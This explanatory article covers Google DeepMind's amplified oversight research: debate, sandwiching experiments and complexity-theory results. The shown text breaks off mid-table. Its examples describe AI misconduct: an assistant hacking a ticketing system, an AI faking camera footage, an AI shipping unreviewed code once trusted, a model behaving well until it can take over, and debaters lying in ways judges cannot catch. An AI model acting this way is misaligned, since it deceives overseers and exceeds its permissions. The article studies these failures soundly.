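# Google DeepMind's amplified oversight agenda: between worst-case theory and empirical testing

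## What is amplified oversight, and why would anyone need it?

Amplified oversight is AI safety research at Google DeepMind on using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, including systems that know more or reason better than the judges. Outside DeepMind, the field is usually called scalable oversight. The researchers want these judgements mainly for training. Developers train a model by rewarding its good outputs, and if they can no longer tell which outputs are good, they will end up rewarding the wrong ones. The method DeepMind has studied most is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge picks the winner.

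### Training on human ratings

A large language model is first trained to predict text, which does not by itself make it a useful assistant. Developers can then have people write good answers for the model to imitate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's long statement of its safety plans, notes that these answers are costly to write and do not show how one response compares with another. Developers therefore also have people compare answers the model has written, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

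It works because judging a task is often easier than doing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot learning to do a backflip. Anyone can see whether the backflip succeeded, even though hardly anyone could control the robot's joints to perform one.

But the training rewards approval, which is only a stand-in for quality. For instance, reward models tend to favour long answers. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. Raters may prefer informative answers, which are often longer, and the reward model mistakenly learns to reward length. Or tired raters may themselves assume that longer answers are better, and the language model learns to exploit this. Models similarly learn to flatter when raters give higher scores to answers that match their own views. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) describes the general danger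 that unreliable feedback rewards behaviour that looks good but is not what anyone wanted.

Those failures are fairly mild, and people did notice them. DeepMind's researchers worry more about failures that raters could not notice. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, and even Go experts did not see its strength when AlphaGo played it. A human grading AlphaGo's moves one at a time would probably have marked this one down, and a program that learned from those grades would have stopped playing such moves. This hardly matters in Go, where the rules determine who won, but most work people want from AI has no such final score.

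The other example is a legal contract several thousand pages long, drafted by an AI. Here the lawyers can understand every clause, but they don't have time to check that the whole text does what the client asked for, so even a single rating is prohibitively expensive. Suppose a second AI has learned to find flaws in contracts. It can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly decide whether they defeat the client's purpose. The AI does the hard part, which is finding the flaw, and the person makes the judgment that depends on knowing what the client wanted.

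In 2025, Shah and colleagues observed that AI systems already produced answers that non-experts, or experts in a hurry, struggled to assess, and that experts also struggled to assess answers to some difficult science questions. Geoffrey Irving, first author on the 2018 debate proposal, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the evidence that today's models behave tolerably comes from training in which they were still below human level in many respects. He counts that as a little positive evidence, but thinks it could stop holding quite suddenly once models surpass the people who supervise them.

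### The definition

DeepMind's definition builds on a broader idea, informed oversight, which rests on a particular account of misalignment. Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour misaligned when it causes harm for "intrinsic" reasons that its designers would not endorse, meaning reasons present in the system or its training. If an AI jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral, they class this as a mistake, not misalignment, because the harm depends on a fact outside the system.

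If misalignment is always a matter of reasons inside the system, then an overseer could in principle rule it out by knowing everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output and always judging correctly whether to endorse that output. This is the principle of informed oversight. "Knew" here includes rules of thumb that the model learned in training but could not put into words, much as people act on unconscious biases they cannot report. Even perfect informed oversight would not catch dangers the AI had no inkling of, such as unsuspected destructive properties in a new chemical compound that someone asked it for.

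Nobody knows how to give an overseer everything a large model knows. Amplified oversight cuts the ambition down to a single case, one input and the output that the AI gave in response. The aim is for a human to give feedback on that pair which is as good as the human could give after meeting two conditions:

1. the human "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output"; and
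2. the human "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

This standard can serve as a goal, but it is hard to measure against because no such human exists. Researchers can test a method only on questions whose answers they already know from another source. The first condition is also more demanding than it may look, because an AI might act on a statistical pattern that appears across an enormous body of data and has no short description in ordinary language. Shah and colleagues accept that a good method should somehow take such reasons into account. They also acknowledge that when a method reduces a hard question to simple ones, people may be systematically biased even about the simple ones. They suggest that researchers could then try to model the bias and correct for it.

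### Which failures it is meant to prevent

DeepMind's researchers divide the sources of misalignment into those that involve bad feedback and those that don't. Amplified oversight targets the first kind, because better feedback can only fix faults that come from bad feedback.

Specification gaming happens when the training signal is flawed and the AI satisfies it in a way its designers did not intend. Children do this too. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), a DeepMind researcher who used to study how people learn to exploit loopholes, describes a parent who wants to see nothing on the floor and comes back to find every toy piled on the bed. Dragan and colleagues describe an AI assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already hold.

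Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the training signal contains no errors. The AI learns a goal that fits all of its training but leads to unintended behaviour in a new situation. A scenario in Shah and colleagues shows how this differs from specification gaming. An AI writes code, human programmers review it, and the AI earns reward according to how many of its changes go into use. If changes with subtle defects get past the reviewers, the AI is rewarded for writing them, which is specification gaming, and better reviewers would stop it. If the reviewers never missed a defect, an AI whose goal is to write good code and an AI whose goal is to get its code into use would behave identically throughout training and earn identical rewards. The difference would show only later, when the developers trusted the system enough to give it more permissions and less supervision, and the second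 AI found that it could put code into use without review.

Even the best verdicts from reviewers during training could not have distinguished those two systems. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, therefore concede that amplified oversight, even if it worked perfectly, would not clearly be enough for alignment. There is still a case for starting with specification gaming, which Shah and colleagues call very common and hard to avoid. They are much less sure that goal misgeneralisation will produce AI systems with undesirable long-term goals, and put the likelihood anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible".

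### From demonstration to debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei ordered the ways of supervising an AI so that each handles tasks too hard for the one before. In the first, a person demonstrates the task and the AI imitates it. If people cannot do the task but can recognise success, they rate the AI's attempts, as in RLHF. If they cannot reliably recognise success either, an AI can critique the attempts, pointing out possible faults for the rater to check. Shah and colleagues cite some evidence that critiques help. In one experiment, critiques from a language model consistently helped people find problems in written summaries. In another, raters with such critiques caught more bugs in code than raters without them.

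A critique can also be wrong or object to something harmless, and the rater may be unable to tell. A critique of the critique could help, but it may need a critique of its own. Continuing this process leads to debate. In the 2018 version, two AI systems, called debaters, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things, and one debater's win is the other's loss. The debaters are usually copies of one model, and the judge is weaker than they are, either a person or a less capable model. Experimenters often assign the sides, so that the "honest" debater argues for the true answer and the "dishonest" debater argues for a false one.

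Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. That would win the debate for Alice, but Bob points out that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can't say anything more to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

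The judge in this example hears very little. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer. If Alice had abandoned Alaska at her second turn and proposed Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to the proposal she began with. All the possible arguments about the holiday form an enormous branching tree, and the debate follows one path through it. The hope is that two strong opponents, each looking for the other's weakest point, will pick a path that reveals who was right about the whole tree. Seen this way, even the trouble with AlphaGo has an answer. A novice cannot grade a brilliant move, but a second copy of the program can reply to it, the first can reply to that, and at the end of the game the novice counts the score. (Irving and colleagues also drew on complexity theory to show how far a limited judge could get with ideal debaters.)

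Debate in this form is a training method. Once the model has learned to give answers that would survive a debate, it can answer questions without a debate each time.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The 2018 proposal presented this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. If a debater can build a false argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find, the debate does not help the judge, and training will reward the debater for lying.

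Researchers compare debate with consultancy to test whether having an opponent helps the judge. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge may question it. No second AI has an incentive to expose a misleading argument, so the judge has to detect it alone. If judges were equally accurate in both settings, the opponent would not be helping.

### The name and the people

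DeepMind's researchers began to say "amplified oversight" in 2024. In an update first posted that August, Shah and colleagues explained that "scalable oversight" suggests scaling up to large numbers of situations, as when a company monitors everything its model is doing. They meant the narrower task of supervising any single situation well, however capable the AI is. The switch took a little while. Bridgers had used the old term in the title of her talk that July, and the August update still listed a "scalable oversight" subteam.

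Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team does this work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main one for technical research on existential risk from AI. Its leaders in 2024 included Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. Jonah Brown-Cohen has led theoretical work on debate and Zachary Kenton has led experiments on it, while Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers study how AI can assist human raters. Shah and Farquhar report that by July 2026 most of the effort in amplified oversight was going into debate experiments that the team had not yet published.

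Irving wrote the debate proposal at OpenAI with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who is now chief executive of Anthropic. He led OpenAI's Reflection Team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which, according to LawZero's profile *Geoffrey Irving*, covered both general AGI safety and language model safety. He left DeepMind in December 2023 for the British government's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He started there in April 2024 as a research director, as he recounts in *Reflections on AISI*, and later became its chief scientist.

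In the same account, Irving says he no longer believes, as he did when he left DeepMind, that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside the companies. He now thinks that research there has settled into a fairly narrow range of strategies. In June 2026, researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an organisation working on alignment theory, launched a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Irving is a co-founder and the chief scientist of the nonprofit, since renamed Resolution. In its founding post, Resolution argues that the companies' empirical programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligent system is trained, that it will be safe. It proposes to seek that confidence by combining theory and experiment, including research on debate.

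## In what sense is DeepMind's approach a middle course?

Resolution requires grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, but safety researchers have long disagreed about how strong those grounds need to be. Some would trust a training method only if nobody could think of a plausible way it could go badly wrong. Others would improve methods by testing them on existing models, and keep testing as models get better. DeepMind's plan lies between these positions, though "middle course" is an outsider's description and could mean several things.

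### Ruling out every plausible failure

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, described the more demanding standard in 2021 in *My research methodology*. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of avoiding this depend on facts that nobody has established, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a training method that works however those facts turn out. He therefore takes a proposed method, tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, and rejects the method if he finds one. The story can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what he knows about the world. He also rejects methods that would leave the AI unable to compete with less careful rivals.

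Training on human feedback fails this test quickly. Suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans that lead to highly rated ones. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that covertly takes over the cameras and shows people pleasant but fake footage. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and the possibility was enough for him to look for another method.

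Debate fails too, in a story where an AI learns a model of the physical world from a huge amount of video. The model lets the AI predict things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The search that produced the model was far too large to repeat during an argument, so a debater can't break it into steps for a judge to check. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind economically. Developers who use it face the hacked-camera problem again, because the AI may choose a plan whose dangerous effects the judge can't see. Debate, the method DeepMind favours, therefore failed Christiano's standard four years before DeepMind published its plan.

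Christiano's standard is also broader than a worst-case guarantee for a debate protocol. Such a guarantee covers any opponent, but only if its stated assumptions hold, and Christiano often tells stories in which they fail.

Even so, he expects at best some convincing arguments for safety rather than a literal proof, followed by years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one. He put the chance of finding a method that passes at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work mattered. The main attraction of starting with pen and paper was speed, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

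### Measuring progress on present models

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, represent the other standard, empirical adequacy. Working mostly at Anthropic, they developed a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and they decide for themselves when they have succeeded. Experts then check the results. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman AI, except that somebody can find out afterwards whether the model fooled them.

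The aim is to find techniques that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. Bowman and colleagues began by letting people chat with the model, the simplest technique they could think of. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. They had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

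| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, even though the model often made mistakes. But each group had only four people, after the researchers dropped one unusually strong performer from each. The researchers also relaxed Cotra's design by telling participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a real superhuman system. More worryingly, when the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% of the time on the stories. Some participants believed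 false claims that sounded plausible.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that chatting with the model was not good enough for supervising more capable systems. Their approach is to fix this with a better technique and a harder test. Christiano would want more, because a method could pass every test anyone had run and still have a plausible way to fail.

### The trade-off in DeepMind's plan

In their April 2025 statement of DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues contrast safety approaches that could offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time with approaches that are "more ad hoc, empirical, and ready sooner, but with rough edges". This passage is the main textual evidence for calling the plan a middle course.

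DeepMind does use the phrase "intermediate approach", but for a different problem, which is whether to prepare for a danger before there is clear evidence of it. Waiting for harm to happen is unacceptable if it could be severe, but preparing for every imaginable danger would waste effort on some that never arise, and might be counterproductive. DeepMind therefore proposes to work now on dangers that could come from foreseeable improvements in AI, and to leave the others until there is more evidence. It defers the new risks that superintelligence would bring, and "goal drift", in which an AI's reasoning changes the concepts it thinks with and, as a result, its goals.

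Shah and colleagues distinguish DeepMind's plan from its rivals' by its emphasis and aims, not by the choice between proofs and tests. They describe it as most similar to a plan that Anthropic published in 2023, but with significantly more emphasis on monitoring, security and robust training, which means training on a wider range of situations so that good behaviour carries over to new ones. OpenAI's 2022 plan focused on building AI that could do alignment research. Shah and colleagues agree that AI should do such research when it can, but they see this as a way to speed up the work, not as its main aim. This difference may be smaller than it sounds, because they also expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety.

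DeepMind's researchers say they prioritized research areas that already had empirical support or appeared necessary for reducing risk. That brings the plan as a whole closer to Bowman's standard than to Christiano's.

### The assumptions that settle it

How much theory to demand depends on how AI will develop, and Shah and colleagues state five assumptions about this. One is that developers will keep working within the current paradigm, applying more computing power, more data and better algorithms to systems that learn and search. If progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would shrink too. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, they would have to rethink the plan fundamentally.

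DeepMind also assumes that there is no human ceiling, meaning that nothing will stop AI from improving once it matches the most capable people. Chess programs passed that point long ago. By 2024 the strongest had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, a gap that implies a 98.8% expected win rate for the program. Because of this assumption, the plan can't rely purely on human overseers. The assumption also makes theory more attractive, since researchers can't yet experiment on systems that are superhuman in every domain.

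Shah and colleagues, however, find it plausible that by 2030 developers will have built AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They don't predict this, but they want to be ready for it. They therefore concentrate on "anytime" mitigations, which a developer could quickly add to the current way of training models whenever they became necessary. This excludes a theory that might take twenty years to complete. They think some slower research is worth funding, including agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and formal methods, but they leave it out of the plan.

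Another assumption is that progress could accelerate sharply once AI does AI research. Shah and colleagues discuss a simple growth model in which *r* is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software means more research effort. With a fixed stock of computer chips, each doubling then comes faster than the last if *r* is greater than 1. They cite Erdil and colleagues (2024), who estimated *r* at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

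More recent evidence from the company is mixed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of it. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

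Approximate continuity is the assumption that does most to make a compromise possible. It holds that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. It doesn't limit how fast those inputs can grow, so progress could still be extremely fast in calendar time. It also allows for some jumps, which the plan can handle if they are rare, are confined to narrow abilities, and don't take models from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single step.

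Shah and colleagues support this partly by citing Grace and colleagues (2021), who searched the history of technology for sudden leaps and found few. They also cite Owen (2024), who could predict a model's overall score on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points from models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. They acknowledge that somebody outside the company could discover a way to get much more out of a model already in wide use.

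If continuity holds, developers can test their methods at each stage and find mistaken assumptions as they emerge. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems." They plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave anything beyond that for later.

### Why debate?

Within amplified oversight, Shah and colleagues focused most heavily on debate, for two reasons. First, its theoretical properties let them study some aspects of the problem before superhuman AI exists. For example, researchers can express the worry about lies that are hard to refute in terms of complexity theory, and then look for rules that remove it. Second, language models can now argue in ordinary language, so researchers can also observe some of what happens when imperfect debaters face imperfect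 judges.

The experiments are still harder to run than ordinary training on human ratings. The debaters must learn a game with several turns and an enormous number of possible strategies. The judges must weigh competing arguments, and human judges may lack the patience for this, while model judges may lack the reasoning ability.

Shah and colleagues contrast debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, which leaves flawed feedback as it is and tries to make the model learn the right thing from it, as a bright student can sometimes learn a subject correctly from a textbook full of errors. In the version described in *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers train a large language model on imperfect labels from a smaller one. They might also change the large model's architecture or training objective to make it more likely to learn what they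 intend. But the model could instead learn to reproduce the errors, and there is no good theory of which changes would guarantee that it won't.

Related research shows how this kind of hope can fail. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a language model "knows" without human labels. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity and rewarded it for logical consistency, so that it would not call both a statement and its negation true, hoping it would pick out the truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) then showed that arbitrary features could meet the consistency requirement just as well. In practice, the probes picked up whatever was most prominent in the data.

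Shah and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about improving feedback through debate than about controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it. They say this is "currently" due to their belief about debate's theoretical properties, so unfavourable theoretical results ought to change their minds. Even with debate, they would still depend on generalisation, because debates take so many resources that developers could hold them for only a fraction of what an AI does. The AI would have to apply what it learned from them to everything else.

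### Three meanings of "middle"

The plan might be in the middle because it requires a lower standard of proof than Christiano's. Good evidence supports this reading. Shah and colleagues concede that overseeing AI with superhuman concepts faces significant theoretical challenges in the worst case. They still think overseers have enough advantages to supervise an AI with moderately stronger capabilities, even if the same methods would not work on a superintelligence. A proposal with that limit would not meet Christiano's standard.

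However, DeepMind's researchers have mainly narrowed the range of systems that a method must handle. Within that range, they still want more than empirical adequacy. They want a protocol to come with "good reasons to believe" that it correctly extends human oversight to things people can't directly understand. They don't think it would be enough for an AI to give convincing explanations of its outputs, because those explanations might be in bad faith.

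Another reading is that researchers use theory to choose the protocol and experiments to check whether the theory's premises are true of real models and people. This best explains why DeepMind prefers debate to weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers can run experiments on either, and the theory was the deciding factor. Shah and colleagues also want theorists to make their work describe more accurately how humans and trusted language models would supervise a superhuman AI, which would bring theory and experiment closer together.

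The text gives less support to the other half of that division. Shah and colleagues ask experimenters to simulate the future capability gap between people and AI, and to find tasks that are neither too simple nor too complex, but they don't list the theory's premises for experimenters to check. An experiment can show whether debate helps a judge without showing which premise was responsible for the result.

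The weakest reading of the plan is as a hedge between theory and experiments, because both depend on debate working. If human judges turn out to be unable to follow the arguments that matter, the theorems will not apply and the experiments will go badly. Agent foundations and formal methods might survive such a result, but Shah and colleagues left them out of the plan. DeepMind does hedge against the failure of amplified oversight as a whole, by monitoring AI systems and restricting what they can do.

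The plan is best described, then, as deliberately limited in ambition, with theory as the main reason for choosing its method within those limits. Since 2025 the team has moved further towards working on present models. Shah and Farquhar still recommend the 2025 document as the best statement of their overall vision, but in July 2026 they described the team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its work into production. The team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day alignment problems because it considered them poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will substantially accelerate AI research that progress on aligning current models has a good chance of transferring to those systems. They make this argument about a newer strand of their work, not about debate, but it makes the team as a whole more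 dependent on continuity between current and future models.

### If continuity fails

Speaking for himself, Shah told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. If the team found itself unprepared for what was coming, the options would include slowing down, pausing development or going to governments. All of this requires some warning, and Shah and colleagues say that if AI jumped in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

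Such a jump in ability would undermine the experiments more than the theorems. A worst-case guarantee covers opponents of any ability, so the jump would not refute it, though nobody would know whether its assumptions about the judge still held. The experiments would have tested judges only against debaters moderately stronger than themselves, and there would be no intermediate systems on which to repeat them. DeepMind would then have to rely on theory alone, which it had never expected to do.

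Even if capabilities grow smoothly, the value of the evidence from tests could change abruptly. Shah pointed out in the same interview that AI systems will at some stage go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough. A misaligned AI that knew where this point lay could behave well until it got there, so safety methods have to work after that point even though all the tests took place before it. Shah does not regard the success of alignment methods on today's models as much evidence about superhuman ones. Irving shares that doubt, and told Tom Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

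Approximate continuity doesn't answer this, because it concerns how capabilities grow with computing power, data and research effort. The compromise also requires that a method which works at one level of capability will keep working at the next. Shah replies that many of the underlying problems, including the difficulty of oversight, will appear early enough for researchers to study them and improve their methods. That is reasonable for a judge's mistakes, which experimenters can produce and count today, but less reassuring for a model that has a reason to wait before misbehaving.

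## What has been proved about debate?

The theory of debate uses ideas from computational complexity, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei asked how hard a question a weak judge could settle if both debaters played perfectly. The answer was encouraging, but no real AI plays perfectly. Theorists, many of them at DeepMind, have since looked for similar guarantees that require less of the debaters and the judge.

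### A weak judge and two perfect debaters

Complexity theorists count a procedure as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For a problem of size 100, a cubic procedure takes a million steps. A procedure takes exponential time if its number of steps doubles with each unit added to the problem's size. At size 100, it takes more than 10³⁰ steps, which no computer could finish.

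P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those where a "yes" comes with a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the solution is hard to find. It includes the question of whether a school can fit its exams into two weeks without clashes, since anyone can check a finished timetable. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, because a computer can try each line of play in turn, reusing the same memory. Each class contains the one before it, and most complexity theorists believe that each is also larger, though nobody has proved even that NP is larger than P.

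Irving and colleagues matched these classes to ways of supervising an AI. They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time procedure and gave the AI unlimited computing power. An AI that imitates the judge's own answers can handle questions in P, and one that proposes solutions for the judge to check, as in RLHF, can handle questions in NP. To be sure of winning a debate, Alice needs an opening statement that leaves her with an answer to every reply Bob could make, and each of those answers must do the same for his next reply, and so on. With polynomially many turns, questions of this form make up PSPACE. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under whom perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer.

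Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't test a million of them. Alice therefore has to split her total into primes below 500,000 and primes above. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits it again, and after 20 splits they are arguing about one number. The judge only has to test that number and check that Alice's figures add up at each split.

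The judge has followed only one path through a tree with a million ends. That is enough because two true figures can't add up to a false total. Whenever Alice gives a false total, at least one of the two figures below it must also be false, and Bob can choose that one. If Alice had told the truth at the start, he would have had no false figure to choose. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds would settle a count over 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, provided that the debaters knew the count.

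Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect any real system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They took it as a sign that the strength of the models, rather than the weakness of the judge, could limit what debate achieves. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption of perfect play. According to *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, debate reaches a smaller class if one drops that assumption and counts only the problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can verify.

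### Answers that shift with the question

Every figure in the prime-counting debate has one meaning, but words in ordinary language can have several. In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles at OpenAI (*Writeup*). In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

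If the opponent denied that the iceberg displaced more water, the dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does displace more. If the opponent denied that the tub would overflow, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together. No single meaning made both steps true. The honest debater had very little space to explain this to the judge, and often failed.

Shah and colleagues call the tactic path-dependent lying, because the lie changes with the path the debate takes. Cross-examination is meant to block it by letting the honest debater question a copy of the opponent, taken just after the opponent made the statement. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The honest debater can also put the same question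 to several copies. If their answers agree, one of the two steps is plainly false, and if they disagree, the judge can see the contradiction.

Copying a language model is easy, because anyone can delete the later messages and ask it again. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one partner out of the room.

Cross-examination also extends what perfect debaters can prove to the judge from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains questions whose solutions may be exponentially long. Suppose Alice claims that a table of 2¹⁰⁰ cells, too large for anyone to write down, can be filled in without breaking certain rules about neighbouring cells. In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask about particular cells, but Alice can invent each value to fit the ones she has already given. With cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a fresh copy of Alice that doesn't know what else he has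 asked. To answer consistently, the copies must all have the same table in mind. If that table breaks a rule anywhere, Bob can ask for the few cells involved and show them to the judge.

Barnes and colleagues thought training might run into a problem because each debater would benefit from coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither debater could gain by changing its own.

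### Limiting the honest debater

All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The honest debater has to know the true number of primes among 2¹⁰⁰ numbers to defend it, along with the count for whichever half, quarter or eighth comes up next. A real debater who can't tell which half contains the lie has to guess, and a dishonest opponent may exploit this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither of them can locate. The 2018 theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that honesty wins when debaters have limited computing power.

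*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computation for the honest debater only. It gives the honest debater polynomial time and the judge much less, but still requires the honest debater to win against a dishonest one with unlimited computation.

They model the task as a computation, a set of instructions carried out one step at a time. For a language model, the instructions could be in plain English, and the transcript, or record of the steps, would be the text the model writes as it works. Some steps call for a human judgement, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. The human is modelled as an oracle, which returns an answer without revealing how it got there. The oracle can also stand for a web search or a sensor reading.

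Treating people as black boxes gives a reason to have two debaters. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that one untrusted but very powerful party can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, without an opponent. But the method turns the problem into algebra and tests it at random values, which nobody can do with a person. The general theorem is false once a computation may consult a black box, but adding a second party with opposite interests restores it.

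In the basic protocol, Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes out the whole transcript. Bob carries out the computation himself and names one step that he thinks Alice got wrong. The judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on, asking the human if necessary. Bob wins if the step is wrong; otherwise Alice wins. This is a form of cross-examination, because Alice has committed herself to every step and the judge reads only the part in dispute.

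Without cross-examination, the debaters have to search for an error by halving, as they did with the primes. Alice describes the computer's entire memory at the midpoint of the computation, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until a single step is left.

### One false step in a million

Suppose Alice reviews a long contract and says it passes. The review takes 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), and 50,000 of them require a human judgement about some clause. At step 700,000, a human would call a clause ambiguous, but Alice has recorded it as clear. Every later step follows correctly from that false entry, so the contract passes when it should have failed.

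With cross-examination, Bob repeats the review, predicting what a human would say at each of the 50,000 points, and compares his transcript with Alice's. The transcripts first differ at step 700,000. Bob gives the judge that number, the judge shows the clause to a person, and Alice loses. At two minutes a judgement, the debate took two minutes of human time, while a person checking all 50,000 points would have needed nearly 1,700 hours.

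With halving, Bob agrees with Alice's description of the memory at step 524,288 but not at step 786,432. He agrees again at 655,360 and disagrees at 720,896. After 20 rounds they reach the same clause. The judge has more to read, because each description covers the whole memory. If the memory holds a million bits and a clause takes 4,000 bits, the requirements are roughly as follows.

| | Halving | Cross-examination |
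|---|---|---|
| Steps to produce an honest transcript | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| Steps for Bob to find the error | at most 2.1 million | 1.05 million |
| Bits that the judge reads | 20 million | 84,000, mostly the addresses of entries |
| Human judgements | 1 | 1 |

Extra computing power wouldn't help Alice. Any transcript that reaches the wrong result must contain at least one wrong step, and Bob can find one by doing the work once. But he has to know what the human would say. If his predictions were right 99.99% of the time, he would still be wrong about five of the 50,000 judgements on average, and he would lose if he challenged Alice on one of those.

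Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved general bounds of this kind. In the table below, T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to the human. O(…) means "grows no faster than", ignoring constant factors, so O(1) means the number doesn't grow. K measures sensitivity and matters only when human answers vary.

| Human answers | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
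|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
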